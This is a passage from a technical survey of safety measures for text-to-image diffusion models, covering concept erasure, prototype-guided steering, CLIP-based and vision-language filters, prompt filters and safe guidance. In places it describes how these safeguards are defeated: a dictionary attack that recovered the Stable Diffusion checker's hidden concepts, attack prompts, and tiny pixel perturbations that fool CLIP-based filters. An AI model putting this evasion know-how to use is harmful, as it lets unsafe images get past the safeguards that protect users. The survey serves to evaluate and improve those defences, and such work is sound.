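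Removing what remains is harder, and Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) call it "largely an open problem" in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Their method looks for a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes match. On short biographies encoded by BERT in 768 dimensions, one version reduced a gender classifier's accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected by chance. That version kept only 150 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

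Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that the best earlier methods they tested left classifiers 8 to 14 points above chance. Their own method, which minimises a general measure of statistical dependence, brought classifiers down to chance but made the representations less useful. The loss was smaller with representations from more capable language models, which suggests that part of it comes from the encoder and not from the concept.

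Newer erasure methods preserve more information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to compress an embedding into a code independent of the concept. They train a second network to rebuild the original embedding from the code and the concept's value. On the biographies, their method kept accuracy on profession at about 74% while reducing accuracy on gender to near chance. The method of Akbari and colleagues kept 56% to 61% on profession. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham prove that erasure is complete if the code is fully independent of the concept and the reconstruction is perfect, but training guarantees neither. Avitan and colleagues reduced average leakage to 1.6 points or less, but caution that they measured it with one type of classifier.

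These experiments show that encoders represent a good deal about a concept beyond its average. This extra information need not take the form of separate clusters, because two classes with the same average can differ in shape even if neither has clusters.

Another weakness of averages is that they include whatever tends to accompany the concept in the examples. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Making the averages equal for images with and without a tube lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. In the same way, if most of a designer's examples of nudity are set in bedrooms, the difference between the harmful and safe centroids partly represents bedrooms.

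### Several prototypes in place of one centroid

In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems for image generators. They use paired images to separate the concept from its surroundings and keep several averages, called *prototypes*. Their method steers sampling without changing the generator's weights.

For each harmful concept, the method starts with 400 prompts, each paired with a counterpart that omits the concept and keeps everything else. For example, a prompt about a couple in a dressing room has a nude silhouette in one version and casual clothing in the other. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates four images from each version with matching random seeds, so that the two sets differ mainly in the concept. CLIP encodes all eight images. Subtracting each of the four embeddings without the concept from each of the four with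 it gives 16 difference vectors per pair of prompts.

The subtraction cancels the component that all image embeddings share and much of the setting's contribution. The remainder is roughly the change that the concept makes to an image's embedding.

The next step groups the difference vectors with *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm. It assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The final centres are the prototypes. With K = 1, k-means returns the average of all the vectors, so a single centroid is a special case. In the idealised example with K perpendicular modes, K well-placed centres would reduce the discarded variation from 1 − 1/K to zero.

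The prototypes come from images, but Stable Diffusion is conditioned on text, so Cai and colleagues learn a *soft prompt* for each prototype. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that replaces word embeddings and need not correspond to real words. They initialise the sequence randomly and optimise it for 2,000 steps to maximise the cosine between the image prototype and the frozen CLIP text encoder's output for the sequence.

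When a user enters a prompt c, the method compares its embedding with those of all the soft prompts. If the best match p* has a cosine of at least τ, the sampler replaces its usual noise prediction at each step with

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)+\alpha\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]-\beta\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,p^*)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)\big].$$

Here z_t is the noisy compressed picture. The first bracket is ordinary classifier-free guidance towards the prompt, with strength α. The second pushes the picture away from the matching prototype, with strength β. If no prototype reaches τ, sampling continues as usual. Matching depends only on the prompt, so a prompt that resembles none of the prototypes gets no protection, even if the resulting picture is unsafe.

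The main test used I2P, a set of 4,703 user prompts in seven categories of inappropriate content. Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes per concept, all stored in one bank. Q16, an automatic detector of inappropriate images, flagged 35.6% of the images from the unprotected generator and 5.2% of those generated with the method. The table compares this result with three alternatives: TRCE, which retrains the generator; SAFREE, which moves the prompt's embedding away from a toxic subspace; and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which redirects guidance during sampling.

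| Share of images flagged | Unprotected | TRCE | SAFREE | SLD | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 41.1% | 3.8% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 3.4% | 10.9% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 19.2% | 3.8% |
| Sexual | 54.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 16.0% | 10.1% |
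| Violence | 40.1% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 19.7% | 5.8% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 5.7% | 8.8% | 35.6% | 5.2% |

The overall figure for SLD is probably a mistake. It equals the unprotected figure of 35.6%, although six of SLD's seven category figures lie between 16% and 23%. If each prompt belongs to one category, about 70% of the prompts would have to be about hate for SLD's figures to average 35.6%. But with that many hate prompts, the unprotected generator's overall figure could not exceed about 31%. Cai and colleagues copied the SLD row from the TRCE paper, so the error may have arisen before or during the copying.

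The prototype method clearly improves on the unprotected generator and on SAFREE. It leads TRCE by half a percentage point, but TRCE does better on illegal activity and shocking content. P4D attack prompts succeeded 91.3% of the time against the unprotected generator, 14.5% against the prototype method, and 2.0% against TRCE. Cai and colleagues did not design the prototype method for such attacks. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of having several prototypes, because the systems also differ in many other ways.

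### How many prototypes a concept needs

A more direct test varies only K, the number of prototypes. Cai and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 prototypes for sexual content. They measured how often a nudity detector flagged the pictures and how well the pictures matched their prompts, using CLIP similarity. From K = 1 to K = 16, detections gradually fell, and so did the match with the prompt. Beyond 16, the match largely recovered, and they describe suppression as still competitive. The pattern for shocking content was similar.

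A single average removed these two concepts less effectively than 16 averages did. But with 16, the images matched their prompts less closely, and part of the improvement may reflect stronger interference with image generation. A larger bank also gives every prompt, including harmless ones, more chances to match a prototype. The prompts for the sexual-content test came from I2P, the benchmark for the main results, so the choice of 16 may suit I2P better than other prompts.

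Adding more prototypes did not help steadily either. Cai and colleagues conclude that very large sets bring diminishing returns and may add noise. Their own prototypes at K = 16 already contain some noise. They interpreted each prototype by finding the words in CLIP's vocabulary with the most similar embeddings. For sexual content, several prototypes matched words for nudity or lingerie with cosines around 0.2. Another prototype, which they label as noise, matched "receptor" and "anesthesia" with cosines of 0.07 or less.

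Other prototypes describe a concept's surroundings, despite the paired prompts. One for violence lies near "bartender" and "waitress", and one for harassment lies near "boardroom" and "offices". Five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity concern graffiti and wall painting. A prototype for shocking content has "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth" among its nearest words. The cosine similarities are below 0.1, so the words describe the prototype poorly, but steering pictures away from it could suppress harmless images of Black people. Adding reference points can improve coverage but reduce selectivity.

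Smaller groups also give less reliable averages. With 400 prompts and 16 clusters, each prototype is computed from about 25 pairs of prompts on average, whereas a single centroid would use all 400. This risk appeared with the chest X-rays when He and colleagues tried correcting the averages separately for images with and without a collapsed lung. In the group without one, they had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube. A linear classifier could then detect tubes in that group slightly better (AUROC 0.651) than after the single overall correction (0.608).

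For narrow concepts, Cai and colleagues used only one or two averaged prototypes, with one for each artistic style, such as Van Gogh's, and two for each cartoon character, such as Snoopy. When they removed several styles at once, pictures in those styles changed by 0.44 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and pictures of other concepts changed by 0.18. The five rival methods all changed other concepts by at least 0.33, although four of them also changed the targeted styles more. Cai and colleagues varied K, the number of prototypes, only for broad concepts, so it is unknown whether a second prototype would have removed a style more thoroughly.

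## Filters that compare outputs and prompts with reference embeddings

The prototype method compares a prompt with stored reference points and then steers the sampling. A filter makes a similar comparison but only allows or blocks a prompt or image. According to *Disciplined Diffusion*, such checks on prompts and finished images are the most common defence in deployed image generators.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

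The 2022 checker for Stable Diffusion takes the finished picture, adjusts its pixel values to suit CLIP, and computes the picture's embedding. It then compares this embedding with 20 stored vectors, which CLIP's text encoder had produced from words or short phrases. Seventeen of them, r₁ to r₁₇, stand for unsafe concepts. The other three, s₁ to s₃, stand for "special care" concepts. Each vector has its own threshold, τ_i or σ_j. The user gets a black image if, for at least one i,

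$$\cos(\varphi(x),r_i)>\tau_i-\delta,\qquad \delta=\begin{cases}0.01&\text{if }\cos(\varphi(x),s_j)>\sigma_j\text{ for some }j,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A match with a special-care concept never blocks a picture by itself. It only makes the other 17 tests slightly stricter. (The pseudocode that Rando and colleagues give has this adjustment the wrong way round. The original code, as quoted by Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, lowers the thresholds after a match, and so does the version in Bumblebee, a library for the Elixir programming language.)

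A comment in Bumblebee's code describes the thresholds as "hand-engineered". They lie between 0.18 and 0.22, and nine of the 17 are exactly 0.19. The special-care adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of the range between the lowest and highest thresholds. The original code also has a setting, zero by default, that makes the whole filter stricter, with a warning that raising it will block more harmless pictures.

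The developers released the vectors without the phrases they encode, and later explained that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases with a dictionary attack, a technique also used to guess weak passwords from their scrambled form. They ran CLIP's text encoder on long lists of words, including the 10,000 most common English words and several lists of obscenities, and looked for outputs whose cosine similarity to a stored vector was 1. Encoding and comparing the words took about a minute on one rented graphics card. They identified 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. A plain-text list of the concepts, later found in an obscure repository, confirmed the results.

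All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, such as "porn", "naked" and "explicit content". None concerns violence, and the checker let through pictures of a bloody killing. The special-care concepts are "young girl", "young child" and "little girl". When a picture seems to show a child, the checker lowers the thresholds of the 17 sexual concepts, which makes it stricter about sexual pictures but doesn't help it detect violence, so violent pictures of children still pass.

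The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, using 15 random seeds, and the checker blocked eight of the results because they were too close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). It blocked none when the same prompt had Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. The reference points and thresholds were the same each time, so the difference probably comes from associations CLIP had learned. Boykis got a black image from a prompt about dolphins, and some abstract pictures matched both "nude" and a special-care concept. These cases show that the checker can make more errors for some people and subjects than for others, but they are too few to give an error rate.

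### What has replaced it

The checker is still available, though it belongs to an older generation of models. In mid-2025, *Text-to-image* in Hugging Face's documentation for its Diffusers library still listed the checker as a component of the Stable Diffusion pipeline, which required one by default. Bumblebee's 2026 documentation lists it as optional.

Newer models come with broader filters. Black Forest Labs, founded by several of Stable Diffusion's creators, supplies *FLUX.2 [dev]* with filters that screen prompts and pictures for sexual content and intellectual property infringement. The licence requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or manual review, and the company says it may contact known users at random to check. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), also from Black Forest Labs, adds that the filters on the company's hosted services cover hate, violence and gore, and self-harm.

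The filtering method also seems to have changed. Example code in *Correct safety filter*, an update to a FLUX repository, loads a component called "PixtralContentFilter". Pixtral is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Judging by the name, the filter uses such a model to check the image instead of comparing CLIP vectors. Black Forest Labs combines filters with other safeguards. It removes sexual material from the training data and fine-tunes the models against abuse before release, and it says the fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98%.

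### Learning the boundary from labelled pictures

The Stable Diffusion checker needs no labelled images because its reference embeddings come from text. Other filters also keep CLIP frozen but learn their decision boundary from labelled examples. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen et al., 2024) describes three such filters that researchers use widely.

*Q16*, which also scored the pictures in the prototype experiments, learns two vectors in place of words, one for morally negative pictures and one for morally positive ones. It learns them from SMID, a set of photographs with moral labels. Q16 flags a picture when it is closer to the negative vector than to the positive one, so its boundary is flat, like the one between a harmful and a safe centroid.

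*MultiHeaded* has a separate small classifier, or head, for each category of harm, and every head takes the same CLIP embedding as input. Its developers trained it on AI-generated images.

The third is the *NSFW Detector* from LAION, which released the public image collections LAION-400M and LAION-5B. LAION trained a head on CLIP embeddings of its own pictures to detect sexual content, then used this detector and Q16 to mark unsafe pictures in both collections. Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from LAION-5B, so filters built on CLIP have been applied to the model's training data as well as its output.

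Qu and colleagues classify MultiHeaded and the NSFW Detector as linear probes. A linear probe flags a picture when w·φ(x) + b > 0, where training sets the weights w and the constant b. For embeddings of length one, the Stable Diffusion rule for a single concept has the same form, with w = r and b = −τ. The boundary is therefore flat in all these cases, and learning changes only its direction and position. A learned direction can express distinctions that no short phrase captures, but it can also pick up features that happened to accompany harm in the training pictures, as with the chest tubes and collapsed lungs.

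The price of learning is a fixed set of categories. A developer can add violence to the Stable Diffusion checker with one word and a threshold, but a learned head needs new labelled pictures for each new category. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) makes this criticism of CLIP-based filters in general, but it applies mainly to the learned ones. (Espresso, the filter that measures an image against an unacceptable and an acceptable concept, can take new concepts as words.)

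### Real and generated pictures

To compare the filters, Qu and colleagues used 158 search terms covering 11 categories of unsafe content to collect real pictures from LAION-5B and generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of mostly Stable Diffusion images. Three of the researchers labelled 12,932 pictures and discarded those they could not judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so even an ideal filter could not match the labels completely.

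They scored each filter by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the filter flags). They tested each filter only on the categories it was meant to cover. The table gives the results for two categories and also includes NudeNet, a nudity detector that does not use CLIP, and GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI.

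| F1 score | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violence, real | Violence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| LAION NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

On real sexual pictures, the Stable Diffusion checker did better than every learned filter and came close to GPT-4V. On real and generated pictures combined, it scored 0.785, ahead of MultiHeaded at 0.757 and the NSFW Detector at 0.738. The checker, with its seventeen phrases and hand-set thresholds, was thus competitive within the one category it covered. Its larger weakness was that it didn't cover other categories of unsafe content.

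Most of the filters did worse on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues attribute this largely to training on photographs, and MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, did better on them. But the Stable Diffusion checker has no trained boundary, and its score still fell by 0.106, almost exactly as much as the NSFW Detector's, so part of the difficulty must come from CLIP's embeddings or the pictures themselves.

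Many of the generated pictures that the filters misclassified were artistic or were grids of smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, Qu and colleagues took real unsafe pictures that the filters had classified correctly, restyled them as oil paintings at six strengths, and arranged them in grids of up to four by four. After discarding cases where the restyling had altered the content, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The accuracy of NudeNet, the NSFW Detector and Q16 generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grids larger. For CLIP, a grid may be a case of dilution, in which harmless detail moves an embedding away from the forbidden concept. Qu and colleagues leave open the policy question of whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form.

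Q16 covers more categories than the other CLIP-based filters but performs unevenly across them. Its combined F1 for real and generated pictures is 0.784 for shocking content and 0.475 for harassment. All the classifiers have difficulty with hate, where Q16 has the best score, 0.533, and GPT-4V gets 0.423. Q16 misses 31% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flags 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V misses 14% and wrongly flags 43%. Both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, including one of a tattooed swastika. Many images are hateful because of what a symbol means to a particular group, so a general description of the picture may not show that it is hateful.

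Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet and treat a picture as unsafe if either flags it. The combination had an F1 of 0.665 over the categories it covers. Many published safety results for image generators depend on it, so its errors affect those results.

Small deliberate changes to a picture affected the CLIP-based filters far more than they affected vision-language models. Qu and colleagues took pictures that each filter had classified correctly and used the filter's gradients to find changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value that would make it misclassify them. Under the strongest attack on the CLIP-based filters, each classified at most 0.2% of the pictures correctly. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, still classified 71% of the real pictures and 59% of the generated ones correctly. Random noise of the same size had hardly any effect on the CLIP-based filters.

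### How well a learned boundary transfers

Training a filter on a new dataset improves its performance on similar pictures, but may not improve it on different ones. Qu and colleagues trained three filters on 80% of their collection and tested them on the remaining 20% and on five outside datasets. One filter used 11 linear heads on frozen CLIP, another used learned vectors as Q16 does, and the third was a fine-tuned LLaVA.

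| F1 score | Linear heads on CLIP | Learned vectors on CLIP | Fine-tuned LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, held-out part | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| SMID (moral labels) | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's data (generated) | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's data | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |

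The linear heads had the highest score on pictures from the same collection and the lowest on four of the five outside datasets. The learned vectors showed nearly the reverse pattern. Both use the same frozen encoder, so a good result on held-out pictures from the same collection is weak evidence of how a filter will do on other datasets.

Qu and colleagues report averages for the outside datasets of 0.752, 0.802, 0.836 and 0.830, in the order of the table's columns. The plain averages of the five scores are 0.703, 0.802, 0.815 and 0.789. They may have weighted the datasets differently, but that would not obviously leave the second average unchanged. On the plain averages, the learned vectors on CLIP are slightly ahead of GPT-4V and close to the fine-tuned LLaVA, so the case for replacing CLIP is weaker on these datasets than the reported averages suggest.

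### Vision-language models that judge against a written policy

A vision-language model can take a written description of each forbidden category as part of its input and output whether an image falls under any of them. In principle, these descriptions can capture exceptions and relations that a single reference vector cannot, and the developer can change the policy by editing the text.

Early versions were slow, expensive and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and $20 to check 1,000 pictures. Its overall F1 was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked only whether a picture was safe, 0.68 when they added the definitions, and 0.71 when they also told it to ignore its own standards. They therefore asked three times per picture and took the majority answer. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its scores probably understate what current models can do.

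Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, trained a smaller model for the task by fine-tuning an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on pictures with several kinds of question and answer. The model has one mode that returns only a label and another that adds an explanation. The table shows the label-only mode on six datasets, each about a single kind of unsafe picture. LLaVAGuard is an earlier vision-language model that other researchers trained as a filter.

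| Accuracy | Hanging | Weapons | Sexual | Cigarettes | Gunmen | Violence | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION NSFW Detector | 8.1% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 15.1% | 0.096 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 44.9% | 0.123 |
| Q16 | 76.5% | 67.0% | 6.5% | 51.6% | 13.9% | 63.9% | 0.562 |
| LLaVAGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 12.7% | 21.0% | 2.184 |
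| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 82.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% | 72.1% | 87.2% | 5.011 |
| SafeVision | 82.0% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 74.0% | 87.7% | 0.065 |

The classifier heads trained on CLIP fail almost completely outside their categories. The NSFW Detector recognises 85.2% of the sexual pictures but none of the pictures of weapons. Q16, which was trained broadly on moral judgement, misses nearly all the sexual pictures.

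A vision-language model does not by itself solve this problem. LLaVAGuard does well on sexual pictures and cigarettes but scores zero on weapons and hangings. Xu and colleagues attribute this to plain fine-tuning on a fixed set of categories, which can damage a model's ability to follow a new policy. They tested SafeVision on eight categories absent from its training data, such as gambling and cults, giving it a written definition and four text examples. It did about as well as general-purpose models and much better than LLaVAGuard. The smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of SafeVision tended to use the categories from its training instead.

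Xu and colleagues were testing their own system, so these results need some caution. A filter that flags nothing would get every safe picture right, so a score of 0.0% suggests that these tests count only unsafe pictures. If so, the table doesn't measure false alarms. The timings are also hard to interpret. Q16 needs little more than one pass through CLIP, yet appears almost nine times slower than a model with 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues had optimised SafeVision for speed, so the timings reflect the software as much as the method.

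SafeVision's accuracy advantage over general models also depends on the test. SafeVision was 92.0% accurate on the collection that supplied its training data, compared with 83.4% for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, which other researchers built, SafeVision was 71.4% accurate and GPT-4o 70.3%. SafeVision's main advantage there was speed. It took 0.3 seconds per picture even when it also wrote an explanation, while GPT-4o took 5 seconds.

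### Filtering the prompt

A prompt filter can stop a request before the generator runs but, like the prototype method, it misses unsafe pictures that come from harmless prompts. The simplest version is a list of forbidden words, which users evade by rephrasing. Embeddings could make this harder because they can be used to compare prompts by meaning. Developers can also use them to filter a language model's prompts, by training a small classifier on the output of a sentence encoder.

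A prompt's embedding reflects all of its words, which can make a single forbidden concept hard to detect. In "a man gets murdered", only the last word matches the concept "murder", and in a longer prompt the other words can easily dominate the embedding. *Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), therefore computes a separate embedding of the prompt for each forbidden concept.

The system uses the generator's own text encoder, frozen, which produces one vector per word or word fragment. On top of it sits a small trainable layer with *cross-attention*, an operation that weights the parts of one text by their relevance to another. The layer turns the concept's vectors into queries Q and the prompt's vectors into keys K and values V, and computes

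$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad h=AV,$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each row of A shows how much every part of the prompt matters to one part of the concept. With the concept "murder", training should put most of the weight on "murdered" and little on "a man gets". The layer runs several such computations in parallel and combines the results into one embedding of the prompt. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if this embedding is close enough to that of the concept, by a cosine threshold, for any concept on the list.

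To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about 578 harmful concepts and then rewrite each one without the harm. For example, "A man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". The loss pulls a concept's embedding towards the unsafe prompt about it and away from all the safe prompts and the unsafe prompts about other concepts. These pairs resemble those in the prototype method, but here they train a layer to identify the harmful words, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

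The list of concepts is an input, so a developer can add a politician's name after an election without retraining. Liu and colleagues tested the layer on 145 concepts it had not seen in training, and on prompts in which synonyms or adversarial text replaced the concept. They report that Latent Guard recognises concepts beyond their exact wording and resists some adversarial prompts. The check adds little computation, since the generator has to encode the prompt anyway and the concepts' embeddings can be stored. The added computation grows with the list, because the layer has to process the prompt once for every concept.

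*Disciplined Diffusion* trains a small network to reshape CLIP's embeddings, using prompts labelled "malicious" or "benign". For a new prompt, the system finds the 11 closest stored examples of each type and combines their similarities into one score per type. A second small network uses the two scores to make a decision. Using 11 neighbours is a compromise between using only the nearest example, where one odd match can mislead the system, and using a centroid, which averages over every mode. For instance, the nearest neighbour of the prompt "a man licking a woman's hair" is an explicit concept, but with 11 neighbours the system correctly treats the prompt as harmless.

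The score was unreliable with three or fewer neighbours. Performance declined with 20 or more, when the set included concepts whose cosine similarity with the prompt was only 0.07 to 0.17.

When the system flags a prompt, it still generates a picture. Before showing it, the system divides the picture's compressed code into patches, disturbs them one at a time, and measures how far each change lowers the CLIP similarity to the harmful neighbours. It then blurs the patches whose changes lower the similarity most. The user gets a partly blurred picture instead of a refusal, which gives an attacker less information about where the filter's boundary lies.

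In tests on four sets of prompts for sexual content, this method removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet counted in the unprotected pictures, compared with 71.2% to 74.7% for the Stable Diffusion checker. On ordinary prompts, it hardly changed the match between picture and text, with a CLIP score of 24.45 compared with 24.56 for the unprotected generator.

The learned reshaping seems to contribute a good deal, since the removal rate on one set of attack prompts fell from 92.8% to 83.2% without it. Blocking flagged prompts outright, with no blurring, gave 74.5%. However, the full system's removal rate in the main results is 99.5% on what appears to be the same set, and *Disciplined Diffusion* does not explain the difference from 92.8%.

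Other details also conflict. The stated rule treats a prompt as unsafe when its safety score is below the threshold, so raising the threshold should flag more prompts. In the experiments it flagged fewer, which suggests that the score there measured harm. The sample outputs show newly composed scenes with clothed figures, which blurring alone could not produce. When the Stable Diffusion checker judged the outputs, 14% to 24% of the attack prompts still led to a picture flagged as harmful, depending on the prompts and the threshold. Some of these may be false alarms by the checker.

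*Disciplined Diffusion* tests only sexual content, although its stored examples can include violence and other categories. It also does not report how often the system flags harmless prompts. That rate largely determines how much computing time the system uses, because checking a prompt takes milliseconds, but once a prompt is flagged, locating the harmful region takes a separate decoding and a CLIP comparison for every patch.

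## Steering a diffusion model away from the region

Guidance corrects the sampling steps so that the generator produces an acceptable picture, whereas a filter withholds or blurs a picture after it is finished. Guidance does not change the generator's weights.

### Safe guidance from Bayes' rule

The correction adjusts the model's *score*, the gradient ∇ log p_t(x_t | c), which gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture x_t would most increase its probability density given the prompt c. The score is approximately −ε_θ/σ_t, where ε_θ is the diffusion model's noise prediction.

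Let o = 1 mean that the finished picture is safe. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_t(x_t\mid c,o=1)=\frac{P(o=1\mid x_t,c)\;p_t(x_t\mid c)}{P(o=1\mid c)}.$$

Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x_t. The denominator does not depend on x_t, so it drops out:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c,o=1)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)+\nabla\log P(o=1\mid x_t,c).$$

The first term is the usual score. The second is the safe guidance, which pushes x_t towards states that are more likely to end in a safe picture. Na and colleagues start from this equation and assume that safety depends only on the finished picture x₀. The probability is then an average over all the pictures that x_t might still become:

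$$P(o=1\mid x_t,c)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(o=1\mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t,c\big].$$

A developer could train a classifier on noisy pictures to estimate this probability, but would have to cover every noise level, which gives up the convenience of a frozen encoder. CLIP expects a clean picture. The nearest thing available during sampling is the average of the possible finished pictures, which *Tweedie's formula* provides:

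$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,c]=\frac{x_t+\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)}{\alpha_t}.$$

The formula follows from the density of the noisy picture x_t given x₀. This density is Gaussian and centred on α_t x₀, so the gradient of its logarithm is (α_t x₀ − x_t)/σ_t². Averaging this gradient over the possible x₀, given x_t and c, gives the score, (α_t E[x₀ | x_t, c] − x_t)/σ_t², and solving for the expectation gives the formula. Substituting the noise prediction then gives the estimate x̂₀ from the start of this report.

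### Scoring the average picture

Let g be a function that scores the safety of a clean picture x₀. The derivation requires E[g(x₀)], the average score of the possible pictures. Guidance methods instead compute g(E[x₀]), the score of the average picture, which can be very different.

Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become either of two finished pictures, which sit at −1 and 1 along some direction, and let the safety score be g(x) = −x², which is highest at x = 0. Both pictures score −1, so the average score is −1, but the average picture is at 0 and scores 0. The gradient of g is also zero there, so the guidance does nothing, although both possible outcomes are unsafe. In a real generator, the two outcomes might be a gunman on the left of the frame and a gunman on the right. Their average is a faint double exposure, which an encoder may not match with "gun".

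Na and colleagues bound the error:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[g(x_0)]-g(\mathbb{E}[x_0])\big|\le L\,m_1.$$

L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the maximum rate at which the score can change, and m₁ is the average distance between the possible pictures and their mean. In the example, L = 2 and m₁ = 1, so the bound is 2 and the actual error is 1. The spread m₁ shrinks as the noise disappears, so the approximation improves during sampling.

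The constant L is less reassuring. It is finite for a neural network, but it must be large for CLIP-based filters, since Qu and colleagues fooled them with tiny pixel changes. The bound also applies to the value of g, not to the gradient that guidance follows.

### Gradients that people cannot see

A function can have accurate values but useless gradients. For example, adding the ripple δ·sin(x/δ²) to a score, with δ = 0.001, changes no value by more than 0.001 but makes the slope swing up to 1,000 above and below its old value. Ordinary training does not rule this out, because a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its training loss and accuracy stay the same, according to a proof cited by Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*.

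The number of pixels makes the problem worse, because tiny changes to each one add up. The CLIP version in Stable Diffusion's filter takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose the similarity to "nude" has an average slope of 0.00005 in each of them. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the similarity, which nobody would notice, then reduces it by about 0.075, enough to take a picture from 0.25 to below the threshold of 0.19.

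*Adversarial training* makes a classifier more robust to such changes. The developer adds a small perturbation to each training picture to raise the loss, then trains the classifier to give the perturbed picture its original label. The attack uses the classifier's gradients, so the loss now depends on them. Classifiers trained this way have *perceptually aligned gradients*, meaning that changing a picture along the gradient towards "hen" adds features that people recognise as a hen's.

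Kawar and colleagues trained such a classifier on noisy ImageNet pictures and used it to guide a diffusion model. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with an ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. Of 5,018 survey answers comparing pairs of pictures, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's picture and 32.4% the ordinary one's. The gain over the ordinary classifier was modest, and the robust classifier's pictures were slightly less varied. They left the extension to CLIP for future work, so their result does not cover the frozen encoders in most safety objectives.

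Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, looked for a remedy that leaves the classifier alone. Their face classifier, which they had trained on clean pictures, was down to guessing before a quarter of the noise steps had passed. Applying it to the estimate x̂₀ restored most of the accuracy. The gradients still jumped from one step to the next more than a robust classifier's did, so Vaeth and colleagues replaced the current gradient g_t with a moving average:

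$$\nu_t=\beta\,\nu_{\text{previous}}+(1-\beta)\,g_t,\qquad \beta=0.99.$$

The average starts at zero, which keeps the guidance weak during the first, least reliable steps. On small pictures of faces, this setup produced pictures that matched real ones of the target class better than those made by guidance with the robust classifier. On a synthetic set of sports balls, the share of pictures that the classifier recognised as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%. The FID, which measures distance to real pictures of baseballs, fell from 155.2 to 18.5, which suggests that the pictures themselves had changed, not only the classifier's score.

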